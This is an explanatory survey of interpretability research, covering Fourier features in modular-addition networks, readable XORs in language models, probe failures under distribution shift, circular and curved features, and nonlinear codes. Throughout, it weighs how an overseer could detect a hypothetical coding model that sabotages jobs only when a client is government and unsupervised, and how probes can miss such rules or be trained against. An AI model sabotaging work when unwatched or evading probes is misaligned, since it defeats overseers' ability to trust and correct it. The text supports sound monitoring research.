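No single neuron represents the answer. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, 433 of the 512 hidden neurons each closely follow a formula with a single frequency, with an average of 87 neurons per frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports the same specialization in fully connected networks, where the random starting weights determine which frequencies the network learns. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds that recurrent networks, which receive the numbers one at a time, also use only a few frequencies.

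The training method affects how many frequencies and neurons the computation uses, although the algorithm stays the same. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* add modulo 31, for which 15 frequencies are available, and have 256 neurons in their first hidden layer. When they were trained with ordinary gradients and the Adam optimizer, recovering 95 percent of the full accuracy required keeping only the strongest frequencies, 6.7 on average. The average was 9.3 with deep feedback control, which replaces the gradient with signals from a feedback controller. About 154 neurons took part with ordinary gradients and 235 with deep feedback control, as estimated from how evenly the neurons' outgoing weights are distributed.

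Giving every neuron an equally strong learning signal raised the count to 254. The neurons also became more specialized, with the average share of a neuron's strongest frequency rising from 67 to 88 percent. A computation can therefore involve more neurons while each one becomes easier to describe.

Architecture may matter too, but the evidence is weak. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) measured how much of the variation in the learned number vectors falls on the five strongest frequencies for $p = 97$. The share was 98.5 percent in a transformer and about 75 percent in two fully connected networks. It would be roughly 10 percent if all frequencies were equally strong. The paper suggests that attention favors sparse solutions, but it analyzed only one run of each network, and the transformer also had a different optimizer and much stronger weight decay. In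 addition, one of the transformer's five strongest frequencies is 0, a constant that carries no information about the number.

Delayed generalization does not seem to cause the waves. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compares networks that grokked with networks that improved steadily, and finds that both learned the same kind of features. On a measure that equals 1 when a neuron uses a single wave, neurons averaged 0.43 in the networks that grokked and 0.53 in those that improved steadily.

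### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues described a different solution in 2023, which they called the *pizza* algorithm, as opposed to the *clock* algorithm above. Instead of multiplying coordinates, it starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. The line from the center through this midpoint lies at half the summed angle, so doubling its angle gives the angle of the sum. But the midpoint is close to the center when the two points are nearly opposite each other, which makes the signal weak. The score for candidate $c$ at frequency $k$ is

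$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p} .$$

The second factor is the clock score, and the first shrinks it by an amount that depends on the difference between the inputs. For $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, the first factor is 0.22 at frequency 1 and 0.90 at frequency 2. Using several frequencies therefore also helps this algorithm handle input pairs for which one frequency is nearly useless.

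Both algorithms can give correct answers, and an explanation can fit most of a network's output while describing the wrong one. *Grokking Can Be Steered* generated artificial scores from the pizza formula, and the waves of the clock algorithm still accounted for 81 percent of the variance. The paper distinguished the algorithms by checking whether the right answer's score changes with the difference between $a$ and $b$, as it does in the pizza algorithm. The score barely changed in any of its networks, so none of them used the pizza algorithm.

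### What it took to find the algorithm

In an earlier write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) stress that Nanda did not predict the algorithm. Plots of the activations over all pairs of inputs showed regular waves, for which Fourier analysis is the standard tool. In the Fourier basis, only a few of the many components were large. The researchers therefore didn't need to know the algorithm in advance, but they had to recognize the pattern and know the mathematics that fits it.

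The researchers also had advantages that an overseer of a language model lacks. The network performed only one task, and they knew the correct output for every input and could run all 12,769 inputs. In a later review of the work, Nanda described his techniques as very specific to this task and "not very useful on real models". He also warned that people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret.

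Having only two inputs also keeps the search small. As with parities of fair bits, a wave in $a+b$ is uncorrelated with every wave in $a$ alone or in $b$ alone, so finding part of the rule does not help find the rest. But a computer can test every combination of frequencies for two inputs modulo 113, because there are only 12,769, whereas ten inputs would allow about $3 \times 10^{20}$.

No published experiment appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on a modular-addition network and described its latents, so one can only infer what the latents would represent. A latent's activity cannot be negative, so a single latent cannot follow a wave through its full cycle, but it can respond to one arc of a circle. At frequency 14, neighboring points on the circle belong to sums that differ by 8, so a latent centered on the sum 0 would respond most strongly to the sums 0, 8, 105, 16 and 97. Someone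 labeling the latent from these sums would see no obvious rule unless they knew the frequency.

A large enough dictionary might instead assign one latent to each answer, which would be easy to label but would hide how the network adds. The by-products make either outcome less certain. In networks of this kind, more than half of the variation may cancel out before it reaches the output, but the autoencoder still has to reconstruct it, so many of its latents could represent waves that don't affect the answer.

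## XORs of unrelated features in language models

Networks trained on parities or modular addition compute joint features because their task requires it, but language models may also contain many XORs that they don't need for any task. In 2023, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that models that represent two features linearly often represent their XOR linearly too. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah's suggestion.

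### How the dispute began

The dispute was about *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method intended to find what a model believes without using labels. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending with each answer. From each text's activation, it subtracts the average activation of all texts with the same answer, so that the probe cannot just rely on the last word. It then fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability, aiming for the two probabilities to be confident and add up to 1.

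In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma, Shah and colleagues tested CCS on movie reviews that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla had to classify as positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent. In many of the 50 runs, it instead learned to identify the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

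To do this, the probe has to read the XOR of the answer and the random word. For a "Banana" prompt, it might score the text with the answer "positive" high and the text with "negative" low. For a "Shed" prompt, it must then do the opposite. Subtracting the averages removes the direction for the answer but not a direction for the XOR.

Marks doubted that the model had such a direction. Shah replied that it would be useful. Since every function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, a model that stores the XOR of two features along a third direction can compute any yes-or-no function of the two as a weighted sum. Shah guessed that models commonly store XORs this way but did not claim that they do so for every pair of features. Marks called the claim about every pair *representation of arbitrary XORs* and tested it.

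### Alice, Bob and "not"

Marks used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and a negated version of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activation on the final period of each statement. He fitted linear probes to 80 percent of the data and tested them on the remainder.

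Tracking whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears in a statement has no obvious use for the model. A probe that can use only the two separate features reaches 75 percent accuracy on this XOR by classifying a statement as positive whenever at least one of the words appears. Marks's probe was nearly perfect, and it stayed accurate after he centered the negated and unnegated statements separately, which made "not" itself undetectable to a linear probe. He got similar results when the names came at the end, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

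As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but the probe for their XOR did not exceed 75 percent accuracy. Detecting the XOR with a probe therefore seems to depend on the model's training.

Readers of these quick experiments noticed that some control probes scored well below 50 percent. This was probably because of how Marks split a small, balanced dataset. If five of ten statements about India are true and most of the true ones go into the training set, most of the India statements in the test set are false. A probe that learns to label statements about India as true then does worse than chance. Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs to check that such scores would not recur.

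Others who tried to reproduce the result had mixed success. One researcher combined the Alice and Bob labels with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, using a different model and 100,000 reviews. Probes for the separate features exceeded 90 percent accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75 percent, depending on the layer. The researcher described this as preliminary. Another group found that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, an XOR probe exceeded 75 percent only at the last layer. One reader predicted that XORs would be readable mainly for a model's most prominent features, which might explain the difference. Nobody appears to have published a systematic replication on current models, so it is unknown how common these XORs are.

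### What equally strong XORs would do to probes

Marks was surprised partly because readable XORs should make ordinary probes fail. Suppose an overseer trains a probe for feature $a$ on data in which an unrelated feature $b$ is always on. In that data, $a$ and its XOR with $b$ carry the same information, so the probe could learn to rely on either. A probe that relies on the XOR will give wrong answers when $b$ is off.

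Write the features as signs, and suppose the activation has three perpendicular components,

$$s\,x_a, \qquad s\,x_b, \qquad r\,x_ax_b,$$

where $s$ is the strength of the basic features and $r$ that of the XOR. If $x_b = 1$ throughout training, the mean-difference direction is proportional to $(s, 0, r)$, and the probe's score is

$$s^2x_a + r^2x_ax_b = (s^2 + r^2x_b)\,x_a .$$

During training, the probe's score is $(s^2+r^2)\,x_a$. When $x_b$ changes to $-1$, the score becomes $(s^2-r^2)\,x_a$. If the XOR is as strong as the basic features ($r=s$), this score is always zero and the probe's accuracy drops to 50 percent.

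Real probes usually do better than that. Marks's probe for whether a statement is true, trained only on "Alice" statements, worked well on "Bob" statements. The most likely explanation is *salience*, meaning how much the activations vary along a direction. When Marks ranked the directions in his data by salience, "not" lay along the first and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onward.

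Shah pointed out that a modest difference in salience may be enough for the basic feature to determine the sign of a probe's score, even if the probe learns a mixture of the two directions. This holds, for example, when the basic feature is twice as strong as the XOR. The table's results include random noise in each coordinate, with a standard deviation of $s/2$.

| Strength of XOR relative to $a$ | Accuracy with $b$ as in training | Accuracy after $b$ changes |
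|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% |
| 25% | 98% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% |
| 75% | 99% | 76% |
| 100% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 150% | 99.98% | 8% |

Accuracy on data like the training data does not reveal the problem. It even rises as the XOR gets stronger, because the XOR is a second copy of the signal in that data.

Marks and Shah still disagreed about how new this problem was. Shah saw it as an ordinary spurious correlation, since the XOR happens to match the feature in the training data. Marks replied that researchers can vary a few suspicious features in their data but cannot control for every Boolean combination of every feature. He agreed that the problem would be minor if the XORs were weak enough.

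### Negation, where the XOR can be stronger

Marks's truth probe did much worse when he trained it on unnegated statements and tested it on negated ones. The XOR of "true" and "negated" is a natural feature, because it is equivalent to whether the statement would be true without the "not". For example, "Chicago is not in Mexico" is true, but "Chicago is in Mexico" is false. A model that retrieves Chicago's location may well represent the truth of the unnegated claim more strongly than the truth of the whole sentence.

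Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The direction's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher on it than a randomly chosen false one, was 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Chance is 0.5, so among negated statements, false ones almost always scored higher than true ones.

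The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements was −0.415. In the three-component model above, this cosine is $(s^2-r^2)/(s^2+r^2)$, which would make the XOR about 1.6 times as strong as truth. Averaging the two truth directions cancels the XOR, and the average direction scored 0.954 on negated statements. Training on both kinds of statement therefore fixes this failure if the overseer knows to vary negation.

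The failure was less common in more capable models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a probe as successful if its AUROC exceeded 0.5. Probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The threshold is low, but in the three-component model a probe passes it exactly when truth is stronger than its XOR with negation. Larger models may therefore represent the truth of the whole sentence more prominently.

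### Useful computation or side effect

Negation gives a model a reason to compute some XORs, but there is no similar reason to compute the XOR of whether a text contains "Alice" and whether it contains "not". Models may compute many combinations early because they cannot yet tell which ones later layers will need. They could not compute all of them, because $N$ features have about $2^N$ XORs when any number of features can be combined. Shah expected models to compute mostly XORs of two features, because XORs of more features are less useful and less likely to arise by accident. Marks objected that the XORs of two features in his tests already looked useless. A model that computes XORs of basic features but not XORs of those XORs would need some way to tell basic features from combinations.

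XORs could also arise as a side effect of imperfect computation. Suppose feature $a$ adds the vector $u$ to the activation, feature $b$ adds $v$, and the two together add a small extra vector $\delta$, perhaps because they share attention heads or neurons. With the features written as 0 or 1, the activation is

$$a\,u + b\,v + ab\,\delta .$$

Since $a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab$, a linear probe can read the XOR exactly as long as $\delta$ is not a linear combination of $u$ and $v$, even if the model never computes the XOR itself. But a smaller $\delta$ requires larger probe weights, which makes it easier for noise to obscure the signal.

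In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that even an untrained layer can produce this effect. If a layer has random weights and enough neurons, and only a few inputs are on at once, a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs with small error. The formula above then gives the XORs.

This seems to conflict with Marks's control, in which the shuffled network had no readable XOR. However, the theorem applies to sufficiently wide layers and does not show that LLaMA's are wide enough. Fabien Roger passed random sign vectors through ten untrained layers and could read XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Marks's control therefore suggests that random weights alone were not enough to make XORs readable in his setting. It does not rule out the explanation Marks favored, that the XORs are side effects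 of useful computation in a trained model.

### Reading an XOR from neurons that compute something else

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how a trained layer can make XORs readable without being trained on them. Its toy network receives 100 on-off inputs, exactly three of which are on, and has one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. A linear readout has to produce the AND of every pair of inputs. There are 4,950 pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron.

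Training produced a dense solution in which every neuron contributes to every output. Each neuron's input weights take one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in a pattern that looks random. For any two inputs $v_1$ and $v_2$, the neurons fall into four groups. Group A has the positive weight on both inputs, B1 only on $v_1$, B2 only on $v_2$, and C on neither. With an offset of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, the groups respond as follows.

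| $v_1$ | $v_2$ | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so suitable weights can produce any function of the two inputs:

$$v_1 \wedge v_2 = 4A - 4B_1 - 4B_2 + 4C,$$
$$v_1 = 4A + \tfrac83 B_1 - 4B_2 - \tfrac83 C,$$
$$v_1 \oplus v_2 = \tfrac{20}{3}B_1 + \tfrac{20}{3}B_2 - \tfrac{40}{3}C .$$

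The XOR can be read from the same neurons as the AND, but the weights that read it have a Euclidean norm of 16.3, compared with 6.8 for $v_1$ alone. Researchers usually fit probes with a penalty on large weights, so when both readouts fit the training data, the probe will tend to learn the basic feature. Newgas notes that a penalty on the weights' absolute values can reverse this tendency in some settings.

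Suppose an overseer fits a mean-difference probe for $v_1$ using only inputs with $v_2 = 0$. If the groups are the same size, the probe's direction is proportional to $(2, 2, -1, -1)$. Its score is 0.1 when $v_1$ is off and 0.6 when $v_1$ is on, so the overseer sets the threshold at the midpoint, 0.35. When $v_2$ is on, the scores become 0.15 and 0.5. The probe still classifies every case correctly, even though the same layer contains a perfectly readable XOR that would have given the wrong answer when $v_2$ is on.

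Newgas's network shows how readable XORs and probes that generalize can coexist. It is less clear whether language models work this way. The toy inputs are sparse, whereas "Alice" and "not" each appeared in half of Marks's statements. Newgas's networks began to learn cruder solutions when ten or more of the 100 inputs were on. The other inputs also add noise to every readout. Reading an XOR of three inputs requires combining eight groups of neurons, and the error grows quickly, which fits Shah's guess that longer XORs would be less readable.

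### Readable does not mean used

Marks counted a feature as linearly represented if a linear probe could predict it accurately. He did not test whether the model used the XOR. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) stresses that a high probe score establishes only that information is available. Later layers might even be unable to use that information. Hänni and colleagues show that two features can be linearly separable by margins too small for the next layer to make their AND separable.

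*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes three increasingly demanding tests: whether a probe works on data like its training data, whether it still works after a deliberate change to the input, and whether editing the signal changes what the model does. Marks's XOR probes passed the first test. The third would involve flipping the XOR component of the activation, leaving the components for "Alice" and "not" unchanged, and checking whether the model's predictions change.

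The evidence that a model uses an XOR is much stronger when the task itself is an XOR. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained small transformers on a rule whose output is the XOR of three neighboring bits. A linear probe for the XOR was at chance after the first layer and 98.4 percent accurate after the second. Zeroing the second layer's output reduced the model's accuracy by 100 percent. Removing a whole layer is a crude intervention, but the XOR is the answer the model has to give, so it must affect the output.

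An overseer can also compute an XOR that is not readable in the model itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) combined the scores of two linear probes, one for whether a prompt was risky and one for whether the model refused, to detect the XOR of the two, which is true when the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A linear combination of the scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, and adding a product of weighted sums raised it to 0.976. If the scores were noise-free and all four combinations of risk and refusal were equally common, any linear combination would get exactly 0.5, so the data were probably far from balanced.

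Marks's result is partly good news for overseeing the coding model that sabotages jobs when exactly one of "government client" and "unsupervised" is true. If the XOR is linearly readable, an overseer with enough labeled examples of sabotage can fit a linear probe to the activations and detect it without knowing which two features matter. This weakens the claim that linear readers cannot detect joint features. But the direction may be faint, and without labels the overseer has to guess the pair from about half a million candidates if there are 1,000 features.

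If a probe can read "exactly one of Alice and not" almost perfectly in a model with no apparent use for it, then an overseer who correctly guesses that a probe can read "exactly one of government and unsupervised" has only weak evidence that the model acts on that rule. The overseer could compare the probe's accuracy with that of probes for arbitrary pairs of equally prominent features, but would still have to intervene on the client and the supervision to show that the model uses the rule.

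## Features that are circles, curves or magnitudes

The XOR of "Alice" and "not" had a direction of its own, so a linear probe could find it. Other features span several directions, and some have no direction at all. Most known examples in language models trace a circle or a curve within a few dimensions, and linear probes can still read much of the feature. The codes that linear probes cannot read come from small networks.

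### Weekdays and months on a circle

In several language models, the activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months of the year. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when such a shape counts as one feature with several dimensions instead of several features. It calls a feature *reducible* if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A place's latitude and longitude might split in the first way. Dog breeds would split in the second way if each breed had its own direction, because a dog has only one breed. A circle splits in neither way, because its two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, have squares that always add up to 1, which makes them dependent, and both are nonzero at most points.

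An irreducible feature can still be linear. Engels and colleagues call the circles linear in the sense that each lies in a plane, where the cosine and sine are each a projection onto a direction. A linear probe can therefore pick out any single day. On a perfect circle, the projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the rest. A probe can also pick out consecutive days, such as the weekend. But no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. If a model misbehaved on exactly those three days, a linear probe restricted to this plane could not separate them from the rest.

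To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly. They then moved the activation at the day's or month's token to another point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this edit changed the answers almost as much as swapping the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

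### Seven points instead of a ring

A circle suggests that the positions between two days also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that adding "very early" or "very late" to a day moved its activation toward the day before or after. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B, then moved the activation along it at layer 28 of 32. The model's answer shifted smoothly from each day to the next. When they moved the activation in a straight line instead, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbors. On a perfect circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the center, far from the points for any of the days.

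Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested whether the curve is continuous in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026) and found seven separate states. They moved the activation along the same kind of curve at layer 2, which leaves almost the whole model to respond. The output changed in steps, barely moving near each day and changing quickly in between. The model's sensitivity to small changes dipped at each of the seven days, and these dips extended outward from the center like spokes.

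Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days on the circle. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large change outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved the activation toward the circle's center along the radius for one of those days. In 32,799 excerpts of web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

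Part of the step pattern comes from the tokens for the weekday names, but a weaker pattern remained when the researchers removed those tokens from the output. Weekdays are also discrete, and a continuous concept such as color might behave differently. Discrete concepts are easier for a sparse autoencoder to represent, because seven latents can cover the weekdays.

### Curves for counting and adding

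Counting gives a model a better reason to use a curve. In text with a fixed line width, a model must track how many characters a line already contains so that it can end the line before a word that would not fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variation, even though a single direction, found by a linear probe on an early layer, explains 98.5 percent of the variation in the count. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which neighboring counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for each count, which would take 150 dimensions.

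Interventions confirmed that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, where the line was 42 characters long, replacing the six-dimensional component with its average for other character counts changed whether the model ended the line.

Whether to start a new line depends on how many characters are left on the current line and how long the next word is. Each quantity gives some information by itself, because the rule is a comparison and not a parity, but neither is enough to decide. The model represents them in nearly perpendicular directions, where a linear boundary separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't.

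In a sparse dictionary trained on the model, ten latents cover the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and two or three are active at a time. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call this local capture in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), as opposed to global capture, in which a small group of latents spans the entire curve. Either way, someone has to notice that the latents belong together. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax" on the interpretation.

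Numbers lie on a more complex curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modeled the activation for a number $a$ as a weighted sum of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and the cosine and sine of $2\pi a/T$ for periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They tested this fit in the language model GPT-J by substituting it for the real activation in addition problems. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for the nine dimensions along which the activations vary most. The fit did worse than those nine dimensions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it does not fully describe how the model represents numbers. They conclude that language models add by combining angles, much as the small modular-addition networks do.

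*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B also uses these periodic features for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into plain addition problems. The model then output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 percent of cases, and it never output a month.

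In Llama 3.1 8B, the circle seems to hold only the day or month named in the question, although Engels and colleagues had described the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. The model combines that day or month with the number to be added at the last token, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle there until several layers later.

### When the size of a projection carries the information

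All of these circles and curves are made of linear features. Linear probes fail when a network stores several things along the same direction and distinguishes them by size. Suppose a network stores three tokens as a single number. Each token is either A, written as $x_i = 1$, or B, written as $x_i = -1$, and the number is

$$h = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 .$$

| Stored number $h$ | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
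|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | B | B | B | B | A | A | A | A |
| Second token | B | B | A | A | B | B | A | A |
| Third token | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The sign of $h$ gives the first token, $x_1$. The best single threshold on $h$ gives the second token, $x_2$, correctly 75 percent of the time and the third, $x_3$, only 62.5 percent of the time. A reader can recover both exactly by working in stages. Subtracting $4x_1$ from $h$ leaves a number whose sign gives $x_2$, and then subtracting $2x_2$ leaves $x_3$.

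*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a code of this kind in small recurrent networks, which keep a single running state as they read. The networks had to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from a set of 30. The researchers edited stored tokens under three assumptions about the code and checked how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

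| Dimensions of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighboring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared directions, different sizes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated at least 95 percent of sequences correctly, but only the edits based on size worked on them. Lack of space probably explains this. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many to keep well apart in 64 dimensions, whereas the size code needs only 30 directions. Linear probes failed on these states, as did an ordinary nonlinear probe that read all positions at once, but a probe that removed one token at a time worked almost perfectly.

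The network reads the state the same way. It outputs the first token, receives that token back as input, and removes it from the state so that it can read the next one. Networks of the same size without this feedback learned linear codes. Saurez and colleagues' division network also learned a code that linear probes could not read, provided that later computation could decode it.

### How a quadratic term recovers a hidden feature

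A small text classifier, built as an interpretability puzzle, stores two unrelated features along one direction. It labels short texts for eight yes-or-no properties. In a hidden layer of 64 units, linear probes have an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties, but only 0.487, about chance, for whether the text mentions a country. A small neural network trained on the same activations has an AUROC of 0.987 for the country property. The projection onto the shared direction has a sign that depends on whether the text is about food, and its magnitude is small when the text mentions a country.

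Round numbers show how this works. Suppose the four combinations are equally common and the projection $p$ has these values:

| | Country | No country |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 3 |
| No food | −1 | −3 |

The average of $p$ is 0 both with and without a country, so by the theorem in the LEACE paper, fitting a linear probe to $p$ gives nothing better than a constant guess. Squaring removes the sign. With a country $p^2$ is 1, without one it is 9, and a threshold of 5 separates the two cases. Since $p$ is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates $x_i$, its square is a weighted sum of their products:

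$$p^2 = \Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)^2 = \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, x_i x_j .$$

A *quadratic probe* is a linear probe that also receives all products of two coordinates as inputs, so it can learn this sum. In the puzzle, the square of the food projection alone detects the country feature with an AUROC of 0.976.

A quadratic probe recovers the parity of two bits for the same reason, because in sign notation that parity is the product $x_1x_2$. It gains nothing on the parity of three fair bits that the activation holds separately, because that parity is uncorrelated with every product of one or two of the bits. The recurrent networks' code needs an even higher degree. In the three-token example, the third token changes seven times as $h$ rises from −7 to 7, so a polynomial in $h$ needs degree seven to follow it. The number of products grows quickly with the degree. An activation with 4,096 coordinates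 has about 8 million products of two coordinates and 11 billion products of three.

A sparse autoencoder could easily miss the country feature. If it had a latent for food, the texts that activated that latent most would be about food and mention no country. Researchers would label the latent "food" from those examples and not notice that weak activity indicates a country.

Researchers can also produce such codes deliberately through training. Penalizing a new version of the classifier during training whenever a linear probe could find the country feature lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.52. A small neural network could still read the feature with an AUROC of 0.97, and the classifier's accuracy on the feature was about 95 percent.

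### Why a nonlinear reader needs limits

An overseer could use unrestricted readers to catch features that linear readers miss, but an unrestricted reader can also find things that the network does not compute. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a common way of testing explanations. In this test, researchers propose an algorithm, look for the part of the activation that holds one of its variables, and swap that part between two inputs. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

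The map from activations to variables is usually linear. Sutter and colleagues show that if the map can be any reversible function, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from every layer. Each activation then identifies its input, so the map can compute the variable's value itself. After a swap, the map can also produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires.

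Flexible maps that do this can also be learned in practice. In one experiment, Pythia language models had to name the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. Models with random weights cannot do this task, yet a flexible map matched them to an algorithm for it with 100 percent accuracy. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. But the flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data.

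Another experiment used a small network that decides whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, which is the opposite of an XOR. Linear maps found the two equality comparisons in the first layers but did much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, but they also reached more than 80 percent accuracy in networks with random weights. Their success in the third layer could therefore mean that the comparisons are still present there or that the maps reconstruct them.

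An overseer who only wants to predict sabotage can use a flexible reader, as long as it works on new jobs. Claiming that the model follows a particular rule requires more evidence. The overseer could run the same kind of reader on a network with random weights, and test it on clients absent from its training data. The evidence is also more convincing if the reader is simple. In the puzzle classifier, a reader that uses one direction and a square does nearly as well as a neural network, so the layer probably stores the feature this way. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

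### Dictionaries with interaction terms

One way to restrict a reader is to let features combine only through products. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, do this with sparse autoencoders. Their encoder stays linear, so each latent still reads one direction. The decoder adds terms for pairs and triples of latents:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\,a_i + \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\,b_{ij} + \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\,c_{ijk} .$$

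The decoder adds the vector $b_{ij}$ when latents $i$ and $j$ are active together, and $c_{ijk}$ when latents $i$, $j$ and $k$ are. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate vector for each, so the design builds all of these vectors from a few dozen shared directions. For GPT-2 Small, this adds only about 3 percent to the autoencoder's parameter count.

The PolySAE paper's main example is "Starbucks". An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to give the company its own latent or describe it as "star" plus "coffee", which would also fit a text that merely mentions both. PolySAE can keep those two latents and add a vector that appears only when both are active. The activation in the previous section, $a\,u + b\,v + ab\,\delta$, has the same form, with $\delta$ as the extra vector, so PolySAE could rebuild it from two latents and their interaction.

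Koromilas and colleagues tested four language models with up to 2 billion parameters on six text classification tasks. For each task they chose a single latent and measured its F1 score, which is high only if the latent identifies most of the relevant texts with few false alarms. PolySAE improved the average score by about 8 points, with a similar reconstruction error. The gain was about 12 points in GPT-2 Small and about 3 in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, but the two tests also differed in other ways, such as the layer used.

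The test uses one latent at a time, so it shows that individual latents became more informative, but it does not measure whether the interaction terms expose joint dependence. The steering experiments do not measure this either. Adding the ordinary directions $a_i$ and $a_j$ of two latents, without the interaction vector, made the compound concept more likely in 71 percent of cases. Ratings by the language model GPT-4o-mini provide more direct evidence that some interactions are meaningful. It rated 70,000 of the pairs with noticeable interactions and gave 12 percent of them a score above 0.9 out of 1 for matching a compound concept.

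PolySAE also learns only what helps rebuild the activation. Suppose the coding model stores "government client" and "unsupervised" separately and combines them in a later layer. The earlier activation then contains no joint component, so the interaction terms would not reveal the rule.

### What has turned up in large language models

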